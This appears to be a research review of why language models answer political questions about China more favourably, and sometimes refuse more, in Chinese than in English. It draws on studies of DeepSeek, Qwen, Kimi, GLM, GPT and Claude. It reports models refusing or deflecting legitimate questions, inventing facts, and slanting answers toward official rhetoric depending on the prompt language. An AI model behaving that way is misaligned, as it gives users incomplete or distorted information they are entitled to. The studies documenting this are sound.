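# Why language models answer political questions about China differently in Chinese and in English

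## What could make a model give different answers in different languages?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, often give substantively different answers to political questions about China depending on the language of the question. The same model tends to be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, and in some tests it also declines more questions in Chinese. Researchers have proposed two main causes. One is that models learn much of their Chinese from the Chinese-language web, which censorship and state media have shaped. The other is that developers in China, whose products must satisfy government content rules, deliberately adjust their models' answers.

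In a typical test, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions such as "Does the National People's Congress represent the people?" in November 2023, once in English and once in Chinese (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). Research assistants then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which language each had come from. On questions about China, they picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as the more favourable about three times in four.

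The same team asked two versions of a small model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. One replied that "China is an autocratic country". The other, which had extra training on 64,000 news articles scripted by the Chinese state, replied that "China is a democratic country", citing "people's democracy". Because both questions were in Chinese, the test did not compare languages, but it does show that a change in training text alone can reverse an answer. If the Chinese and English parts of a model's training text differ in the same way, the model could give both kinds of answer, depending on the language of the question.

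The research makes two comparisons that are best kept separate. The language gap is the difference between one model's answers to the same question in two languages. The origin gap is the difference between the answers that models made in China and models made elsewhere give to the same question in the same language. Comparing a Chinese model answering in Chinese with an American model answering in English measures both gaps at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a 2026 paper on how models from different regions rate political figures, explains that the gaps are hard to separate even with care because a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it applies.

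### How training text becomes an answer

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly web pages. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of repetitions the model holds a good estimate of

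P(next token | all the text before it).

CulturaX, an open training corpus, holds 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Training a model to predict such text does not itself involve checking whether a sentence is true or who originated it. The model becomes more likely to produce a phrase that appears on thousands of pages, whether thousands of people came up with it or one office sent it to thousands of outlets.

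In post-training, developers show the model sample conversations, have people or other models rate its replies, and reward the replies that score well. During this stage, a model that could only continue documents learns to behave like an assistant. It also learns most of what it will decline to discuss.

The vertical bar in the formula means "given", and what is given includes the user's question, so the language of the question affects the answer. When the question is in Chinese, the likely continuations are those that followed similar Chinese passages in the corpus. The two languages also share few tokens, so what a model learns about a Chinese word does not automatically apply to the English word for the same thing. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some parameters mattered mainly for particular groups of languages, and that a model's factual answers agreed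 more across two languages when those languages shared more vocabulary.

Language models only partly separate what they learn in different languages. A model uses the same parameters for every language, and when Waight and colleagues trained one on extra Chinese text, its English answers also shifted, though less than its Chinese ones. A Chinese prompt therefore makes the model draw more on Chinese text, but text in other languages still influences the answer.

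### Where a difference can enter

The pretraining text comes first, and a government can alter it by two routes. It can add material. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda office, sends out scripts that newspapers print as ordinary news, and the wording then travels. Brandon Stewart, one of the *Nature* authors, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". (How much of it ends up in the corpora of Western developers is a separate question, taken up later.)

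A government can also remove material. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) notes that decades of censorship have left developers little Chinese text to collect on some subjects, such as protests and other collective action.

Adding text to the training data should affect a model differently from removing it. Added text makes the official wording likely, so the model answers fluently and in the government's terms. Removal leaves the model with little Chinese text on the subject to learn from, so it may draw on what it learned in English, say something vague, or make something up. Removal is also much harder to study. A researcher can search a corpus for state-scripted sentences, but not for pages that people never wrote because they expected trouble. Waight and colleagues concede that they captured only some of the state's direct intervention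 and almost none of its indirect effects.

Post-training can also make a model's answers differ between languages. A developer may train a model to decline certain subjects or answer them with set phrases, and if most of the training examples are in one language, the model may follow that training more reliably in that language. Waight and colleagues observe that a company could also remove the difference between languages through extensive fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by silently translating every question, but that the underlying influence would remain.

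Hidden instructions, text that a service places before the user's question without showing it, can also affect a model's answers. Western companies use them too, and they can go wrong. xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes instructions that appeared in the output of Alibaba's model Qwen when questions concerned China, including "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world." For other countries' reputations, the stated approach was to stay "neutral and objective". This suggests that Qwen has hidden instructions about China but doesn't prove it, because a model generates a description of its instructions in the same way as any other text. The lines may come from a real hidden prompt, from tendencies learned in post-training, or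 from no particular source.

A service filter is software around a hosted model that blocks questions or deletes answers, often by looking for listed words. A list of Chinese words will miss the same question in English. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship at three levels: a service may censor a single response, shut down and delete the whole conversation, or suspend the user's account after repeated blocked questions. Their published figures cover only single responses because they sent their questions through the programming interface rather than the consumer apps.

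Chatbots that search the web can also give different answers because a search in Chinese returns Chinese-language pages. This can happen even if the model's parameters have no slant. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that answers in Mandarin cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while answers in English never cited Sputnik. When asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, DeepSeek relied on a Sputnik article from May 2026.

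Researchers can partly separate these causes by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. When they run the finished chat model on their own computer, its answers still reflect pretraining and post-training, but not the developer's filter, hidden instructions or search engine. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, behaved differently online and in its downloadable version. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, likewise warns that the same prompt did not always produce the same output through a chat page, a direct connection and a reseller. Researchers cannot separate pretraining from post-training with the finished model alone, because both shaped the same parameters. Some developers also release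 the base model, whose answers reflect pretraining but not post-training. Waight and colleagues started their training experiment from one such model, Meta's Llama 2. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude offer neither the base nor the finished version of those models for download.

The dispute is about whether the difference comes from inherited slant or deliberate political tuning. Inherited slant is bias that a model picks up from its training text without any developer intending it. Deliberate political tuning is the use of post-training, instructions or filters to keep political answers within set limits. Either could make an answer in Chinese more favourable to China than one in English.

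### Refusal, omission and slant

Studies also differ in what they count. The simplest outcome is refusal, where the model declines to answer or gives no reply. Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short replies for stock phrases, such as "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", from the Chinese model ChatGLM.

A model may also answer but leave out the key point, or state something false. Pan and Xu call a response "completely inaccurate" if it lacks the key components of the correct answer. For example, a reply about Gao Yu has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. They found three patterns among such responses: disputing the premise, avoiding the issue, and making up information. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model disputed the premise, replying that no official information in China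 identified him as one. In a case of avoidance, a model described internet censorship as lawful management and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.

Slant is how favourable an answer is to a government, its leaders or its institutions. An answer can be slanted even if every fact in it is correct. *Red AI?* (2023), an early study, put 533 questions about the United States and China to GPT-3.5 models in both Chinese and English. It distinguished slant from facts by comparing the sentiment of the answers separately from their content.

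Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison for demanding political reform. A model asked about him might decline to answer. One of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, which is clearly wrong but doesn't favor the Chinese government. A model could also reply that he was a Nobel laureate whom a Chinese court convicted in accordance with the law, which gives the main facts but takes the government's side. If a developer trained its model to give this last reply where it used to refuse, the model would refuse less often and score better on a test of key facts, but its answers would be more slanted.

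*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. State-aligned framing appeared in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones, but refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, at 3.38% against 4.87%. Counting only refusals would have made the models look a little more open in Chinese. A model that refuses less often can also be inaccurate more often. In Pan and Xu's tests with Chinese prompts, the 2023 model BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time and was completely inaccurate in about 8% of responses, while DeepSeek, tested in 2025, refused about 36% of the time and was completely inaccurate in around 22%.

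Whether a model refuses a request also depends on whom the request is about, regardless of language. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, most of them American. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, and 14% when the target was in a freer country. This difference should not be counted as a language gap.

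### Reading a pairwise percentage

Refusals are easy to count, but measuring slant requires a judge. Many studies use pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the more favourable one. In the GPT-3.5 test, Waight and colleagues translated each answer into the other language so that the judge saw both in English or both in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of the nine assistants who judged the answers chose the one originally written in Chinese.

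The figure means that the judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable in about three comparisons out of four. The zero point is 50%, the score expected if the judges were guessing. The score doesn't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were. If every Chinese answer contained one extra word of praise and the judges always noticed, the score would be 100%. Different situations can also produce the same score. For example, if the Chinese answer were clearly more favourable in half the pairs and the judges had to guess at the rest, the score would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

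A general effect of translation, such as translated Chinese sounding warmer or more official than translated English, cannot explain much of the result. On questions unrelated to China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

Larger studies usually replace the human readers with a model judge, a language model that compares or rates the answers. Some have the judge score each answer on a scale. CEIAS used 0 to 3, where 0 meant the answer stayed with the country in question and 3 meant it barely addressed that country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. Such scores measure how far an answer strayed, but researchers have to trust the judge to apply the scale evenly in both languages.

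### Two scripts, and English as the comparison

Written Chinese comes in two scripts. Mainland China introduced Simplified characters in the 1950s, and Singapore and Malaysia also use them. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters. Many characters are identical in both scripts, but others differ. For example, "country" is 国 in Simplified and 國 in Traditional. In most of the studies here, "Chinese" means text in Simplified characters. Some use the term "Mandarin", which is strictly the name of the spoken language.

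To a model, Simplified and Traditional Chinese are partly different sets of tokens. Their training text also differs, since much Traditional text is produced outside the mainland's press controls. Traditional prompts are still not a clean control for the effect of censorship, because the two scripts share characters. In the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, the effect of state-scripted news in Simplified characters carried over to Traditional Chinese more strongly than to any of the other languages they tested.

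English is the usual comparison because it dominates most training corpora and because some evidence suggests that models process other languages internally through something close to English. But English text about China also reflects its own conventions and political interests, so it isn't a neutral baseline. A gap between the two answers doesn't show whether the Chinese one is too favorable to China, the English one too critical, or both.

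*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) repeated its questions on US–China tensions in Portuguese, and the answers shifted from the English ones only about one-seventh as much as the Mandarin answers did. So most of the Mandarin shift does not come merely from switching out of English. The comparison does not show whether the English or the Mandarin answers are right, though. That requires a fact to check against, such as whether Gao Yu was arrested, and many of the questions in these studies, such as whether a leader did more good than harm, have no such fact.

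## How differently do Chinese models answer in Chinese and in English?

Models made in China usually give answers closer to the Chinese government's position when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. In the tests with the widest gaps, the share of answers that follow the official line is more than twice as high in Chinese. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the subject, and a few tests have found no gap, or found that the English answers were closer to the government's position.

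### Official rhetoric in answers about other countries

One of the widest gaps between Chinese and English answers comes from questions that were mostly not about China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The questions covered topics such as cuisine, geography, elections, press freedom, protests and ethnic minorities. Some asked for a country's position on an international matter, such as the war in Ukraine or the South China Sea disputes. Each model answered all 1,480 questions in English on 2 and 3 April and in Chinese on 28 and 29 April.

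Official rhetoric is easier to recognize in answers about other countries. Mentioning the Communist Party is reasonable in an answer about Chinese politics, but not in one about how Australia views the international order. Kimi's answer to the question about Australia began with Australia but soon turned to China: "Under the leadership of the Communist Party of China, China consistently upholds peaceful development".

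Claude, Anthropic's model, scored every answer on the scale from 0 to 3. An answer scored 1 if it mentioned China unnecessarily and 2 if material about China replaced much of the material about the country in question. The score did not depend on whether the answer was accurate or fair, so a harsh attack on the United States would score 0 unless it used Beijing's framing.

CEIAS counted scores of 2 and 3 as significant insertion. On the ten most affected topics, the shares were as follows.

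| Model | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | +42 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | +40 points |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | +54 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | about 0 |
| Average | 24% | 59% | +35 points |

These ten topics are the worst of the forty. Across the whole English run, excluding Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3, and about two-thirds of those were complete diversions. All four models gave clean answers to questions about cuisine, geography and education.

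The topic of a question mattered much more than the country it was about. On topics such as political opposition, Kimi and DeepSeek switched to official rhetoric in Mandarin whether the country was a friend or a rival of China. Questions about how a country treats its opposition had one of the widest language gaps, with the rate of official rhetoric rising from 23% in English to 65% in Mandarin. On each country's policy towards Taiwan, the rate was already 71% in English, which left less room for a rise, and it reached 95% in Mandarin.

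The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which CEIAS acknowledges. It ran each question only once per model and language, though at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical. Software translated the questions, and a model scored the answers, rather than a panel of human readers who didn't know what they were comparing. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add hidden instructions or run modified versions of a model. The two runs were almost four weeks apart, so a change of host could look like an effect of language.

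The translation matters more than the number of answers suggests. Each model's percentage is based on about 360 answers in each language, but these came from only ten question wordings with the country's name swapped. If one Chinese wording sounded more official than the English, it would have affected about 36 answers. But many of the translations would have to differ in this way to produce gaps of 40 points or more in three models, and Qwen showed no gap with the same translations.

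### Why one model showed no gap

CEIAS suggests that Qwen and GLM may have diverted less often in English because they had fewer hidden instructions, lighter post-training or different training data. This may be right for Qwen, but GLM's clean English answers did not reliably predict its Chinese ones.

Qwen also had the highest rate of the four models, 86%, on the English question about a country's Taiwan policy. If that question is one of the ten most affected, as its scores imply, it contributes 8.6 points to Qwen's average of 14%, and the other nine average about 6%. CEIAS separately analyzed questions about Taiwan itself and found significant insertion in 97.5% of Qwen's answers, 90% of DeepSeek's, 87.5% of Kimi's and 50% of GLM's. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. So Qwen 3.5 seems to state a firm position on Taiwan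 but otherwise keep its answers to the country in the question. The scale also has no level for refusals, so a refusal that didn't mention China may have scored 0.

Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote more favorably about China in Chinese than in English. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had models write about 60 political issues taken from American and Chinese news. They combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and two languages, for 36,000 prompts per model. They then used a language model to classify the texts by stance, having first checked its judgments against human ratings in both languages. On issues concerning China, the share of entirely favorable texts rose from 6.3% in English to 29.5% in Chinese for Qwen-3, and from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The share of critical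 texts fell from about 27% to 11% for Qwen-3 and from 34% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3.

The lack of a gap in Qwen 3.5 may therefore be due to the questions as much as the model. Qwen may have learned what to write about China in Chinese without learning to bring China into answers about Kenya or Poland. Alibaba may also have changed how it trained Qwen between the two versions, and neither test rules that out.

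A model can also show a small gap because it is slanted in both languages. *Model Audit*, a 2026 follow-up to *Nature*'s study of state media, put 828 political prompts about six countries to nine models in English and Chinese. On prompts about China, the model judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer only 59% of the time, but its English answers already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

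To compare models as well as languages, *Cross-Model Audit*, a companion analysis, used a Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players who have not all met. It gives every player a strength *s* so that

odds that A beats B = *s*(A) / *s*(B).

Each player was one model answering in one language, and it won a comparison when the judge found its answer more favorable to China. V4 Pro came first in both languages, with a strength about 40 times the average, so it would win about 40 of 41 comparisons with an average player. The audit excluded the 22.5% of prompts that V4 Pro refused in one or both languages, so the ranking covers only questions that it answered in both.

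### DeepSeek-R1 in two scripts and in English

Questions without sensitive names can also produce a language gap. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in June 2025. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, started with 1,200 news stories in Traditional Chinese. They used another OpenAI model to turn each story into a general question without names, places or dates, and then to translate the questions into Simplified Chinese and English. For example, a report that a factory had laid off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. The two models under test gave 7,200 answers in all.

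GPT-4o then rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five features of Chinese state propaganda, including slogans, emotional appeals and the treatment of dissent. An answer that scored at least 1 on any feature counted as propaganda. A separate rating covered negative framing of the United States.

| | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, propaganda | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
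| o3-mini-high, propaganda | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, anti-US | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| o3-mini-high, anti-US | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates are low because most of the questions were about topics like technology, entertainment and crime. On international relations, GPT-4o flagged propaganda in 23% of R1's Simplified Chinese answers and none of its English ones.

The language of the question affected the rate of propaganda more than who made the model. Switching R1 from Simplified Chinese to English lowered the rate by almost 7 percentage points, whereas replacing R1 with o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese lowered it by 2. In Traditional Chinese, the two models produced 29 and 19 propaganda answers out of 1,200, a difference small enough to be chance. o3-mini-high, an American model with no Chinese regulator to satisfy, showed much the same pattern across languages as R1. Anti-US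 framing appeared only in R1, which suggests that something in how DeepSeek built the model caused it.

The exact figures may be off for three reasons. The judge came from the same company as one of the models. Only one person checked a sample of the judge's ratings, and agreed with about four in five of the propaganda labels it gave R1. R1 sometimes replied in Simplified characters to questions in Traditional ones, which may have raised its rate in Traditional Chinese.

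In a sample of answers, the study also found that R1 used terms associated with the Chinese government that were not in the questions. The questions contained five such terms. R1 added 13 more in Simplified Chinese and 9 in Traditional, but only 1 in English. The American model added 2 in each Chinese script.

### Willingness to answer

In early 2025, a developer who goes by xlr8harder tested whether models would comply with 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. According to TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied readily in English but with only about half of the requests in Chinese.

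Two other results suggest that the difference is not due only to Chinese developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less likely to comply in Chinese. R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity altered to remove censorship, still refused many of the Chinese requests, so Perplexity's changes evidently had not carried over fully into Chinese.

xlr8harder called this a "generalization failure", made worse by the scarcity of uncensored political writing in Chinese. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute told TechCrunch that safeguards generally work unevenly across languages, and that this leaves companies room to enforce different behavior in each. The test itself can't decide between these explanations. It was also small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had translated the requests, which xlr8harder could not check.

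An earlier Qwen model showed the opposite pattern in refusals. Willison (2024) reports that Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English when the developer Leonard Lin tried it in June 2024. However, some of its Chinese replies were nationalist propaganda. Lin and xlr8harder asked different questions, so changes in the model may not fully explain the reversal.

### What the US government found

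The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points that it considers inaccurate or misleading. Its September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these talking points. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them more than twice as often in Chinese (12% of responses) as in English (5%), according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The news site i-HLS, however, described the behavior as consistent across both languages. It reported that the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics.

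Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. It reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Switching from English to a language other than Chinese had little effect, as with the Portuguese prompts in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but in English it was less censored. The new scores can't be compared with the September ones because both the questions and the list of talking points had changed.

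CAISI also works in a political setting. The commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI, and CAISI chose which talking points to count as misleading. That choice affects the overall scores more than it affects the gap between languages, because CAISI used the same list in both.

CAISI's evaluations in 2026 no longer compared political answers by language. CAISI (2026) measured the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, security and safeguards, and a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July covered cyberattacks.

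### Models released since mid-2026

Private companies have done most of the testing of newer models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked hundreds of sensitive questions about China in several languages. Some Chinese models criticized the government openly. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and other governments. This answer is weak evidence of how the same model would respond in Chinese, because GLM-5's results in April differed widely between the two languages.

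The German company Aleph Alpha found less openness in a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics, published in September. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the study. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, deflected the question or refused. The two results are compatible, because some models can answer some questions frankly even if the benchmark average is poor.

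In late October, Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model, censored its answers to political questions in Chinese. Interpretic AI also released its own version of the model with the censorship removed, so it had an interest in finding a problem to fix. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

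### Developer, topic and kind of answer

Chinese rules on AI content apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the public in China, but the models handle the same question differently. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese answers to the same 32 sensitive prompts, 128 answers in all, and identified four strategies. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the answer in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 prompts in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused the prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

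The Chinese models in that study refused questions based on their topic. They refused even the mildest question about Tiananmen, "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 became more reluctant to answer as the wording grew more provocative. A model that reacts only to the topic can differ greatly between languages on a few subjects and hardly at all on the rest. Lim and Röttger found that DeepSeek-V3 differed most between English and Chinese on China's foreign influence campaigns, its role in the fentanyl trade, the treatment of Uyghurs, cyber-espionage and control over Tibet.

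This makes tests with few questions unreliable. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which the China Media Project asked Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. The English answer was the most scripted and blamed bad foreign opinion on misinformation and smears, while the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion. So the gap can reverse, but a single question can't show how often. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that several models seemed to censor Western subjects more than Chinese ones when tested with 8 prompts, but the pattern disappeared with 32.

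*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a broader test that also found no gap. Three Chinese chatbots received over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Most of the other tests used programming interfaces, so filters in the chatbot services may explain part of the disagreement. The test may also have missed a moderate gap, because it used few prompts for so many topics and languages.

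Refusal rates also vary with the task. Pan and Xu's Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of direct political questions, but in Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.7% of the China-related prompts in Chinese and Qwen-3 only 5.3%. Those models mostly completed the tasks but changed the stance. Responses can also change between versions of the same model. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), earlier releases of DeepSeek-R1 at least sometimes attempted a full answer to sensitive questions, whereas the R1-0528 update of May 2025 tended to reply with ready-made slogans.

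*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. In these answers, the models sent the user to official channels, hedged heavily or avoided helping, without refusing outright.

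## Do Western models also answer differently in Chinese?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also tend to describe China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English, although none of these companies has to train its models to satisfy Chinese content rules. Researchers first measured the difference in GPT-3.5 in 2023 and still found it in the American models they tested in 2026. The difference largely disappears on questions unrelated to China.

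### An early test on GPT-3.5

The sociologists Di Zhou and Yinxian Zhang based the political questions in *Red AI?* on reports in which the American and Chinese governments criticize each other, mainly over human rights. They wrote 266 questions about China and 267 about the United States. Half asked for facts, such as "What is China's Gini coefficient?", and half for judgments, such as "How severe is income inequality in China?" They added 184 questions on natural science, which should have the same answer in any language, to measure how often GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other for reasons unrelated to politics.

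The Chinese and English answers agreed only 85.3% of the time on science questions, about as often on questions about the United States, and 72.6% of the time on questions about China. So perhaps half of the disagreement about China was ordinary error. But ordinary error should not consistently favor one side, and in 58 of the 73 pairs that disagreed about China, the Chinese answer was more favorable to China. The English answer was more favorable to the United States in only 22 of the 45 pairs that disagreed about that country.

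In 40 of the 73 pairs that disagreed about China, the Chinese and English answers cited contradictory facts. For example, when Zhou and Zhang asked whether children with rural household registration could attend urban public schools, GPT-3.5 said in Chinese that they had the same educational rights as urban children, but in English that the registration system kept them out. In another 20 pairs the answers took opposite positions, and in the remaining 13 the model avoided a question in Chinese that it had answered in English.

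The two sociologists also trained a classifier to score the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The averages were all below zero, as expected for questions based on accusations.

| Language of the question | About China | About the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| Chinese | −0.16 | −0.32 |

Zhou and Zhang concluded that GPT-3.5 was lenient towards its "own" country in each language and stricter with the other. But the scores for China and the United States come from different questions, so comparing them mixes the effect of language with the difference between the two governments' accusations. Comparing the same questions across languages avoids this problem, and shows that switching to Chinese raised the score on China by 0.40 and the score on the United States by 0.01. GPT-3.5 therefore did not generally favour the country whose language it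 was using, since its tone changed only when the subject was China.

### Hiding the language from the judges

Waight and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a preregistered experiment with 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects. Judges who could not tell which language an answer had come from chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on the China questions and 52.8% of the time on the others.

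Human judges are slow, so the team used language models to judge a larger set of 828 prompts about six countries. In spring 2024, the model judges preferred the Chinese answer about China at these rates.

| Model | Judge | Chinese answer more favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |

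Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so any bias a judge has toward its own company's style can't explain the result. The judge's figure for GPT-3.5 is also close to the human one, although the prompts were not identical. Three assistants labelled a sample of the pairs by majority vote, and the estimates barely changed when the team used those labels to correct for the judges' errors.

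Waight and colleagues point out that the gap grew with model size. The two Claude models are better evidence for this than the two GPT models, because they belong to the same generation, while GPT-4o was both newer and more capable than GPT-3.5. For Opus, the stronger Claude model, the judge preferred the Chinese answer more than seven times as often as the English one. This pattern counts against the view that the language gap is a flaw of weak models.

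The extra prompts also covered countries other than China. On Britain and the United States, neither language was consistently more favorable. On Russia and North Korea, both friendly with Beijing, the judge preferred the Chinese answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. The lowest figure is close to chance, so the effect did not appear in every case. Where it did, the models' Chinese answers seem to reflect some of a foreign-policy outlook as well as a habit of praising China.

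### What people actually ask

Ordinary users may not write neat questions about the National People's Congress, as researchers do, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with questions from real people. They took 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. As judged by GPT-4o, the models' answers were again more favorable in Chinese than in English.

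The team also looked at what Chinese-language users of ChatGPT wanted when they raised political subjects. Half of the requests in its sample were to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. Another 30% were for information or opinions, and 18.4% were for proofreading, translation or summaries. A slant in the model's Chinese output can therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot, through essays and reports that others generated.

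### Does the gap persist in newer models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four of those models. The *Nature* team's *Model Audit* put the same 828 prompts to nine newer ones, two from DeepSeek and seven from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, xAI's Grok 4 and 4.3, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cross-Model Audit* breaks the prompts down into 504 about institutions, 234 about leaders and 90 about countries as a whole. All nine models were more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

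The direction of the result is more informative than a comparison with the 2024 percentages, because the team changed its method in two ways. It used a panel of six model judges instead of one, and it left out any prompt that a model refused in either language. Under the original rules, the judge treated a refusal like any other answer, and the refusal usually lost. A model that refused in English but answered in Chinese would therefore have looked slanted when it was only less willing to answer in English. The new rule separates refusal from slant, but it also removes prompts from the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, so its result covers only the rest, which may be less sensitive. The models often justified refusals by saying that they should not interfere in the affairs of leaders outside China, so the rule may exclude a smaller share of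 the questions about China.

Four of the six judges were also among the nine models tested. A judge's bias toward its own answers would apply to both answers in a pair, so it cannot create a language gap. Waight and colleagues disclose that two of them have financial interests in AI-related companies, and that one, Solomon Messing, took a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper. If these ties influenced the team, they probably made it gentler with American models.

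### American and Chinese models side by side

Lim and Röttger gave the same writing tasks to models from both countries, so their results can show whether the gap is smaller in American models. The American models were GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, both from 2024, and the Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. The table below shows the percentage of favorable texts minus the percentage of critical ones on the 30 issues concerning China. A negative number means that critical texts were more common.

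| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | +41.2 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | +42.5 |

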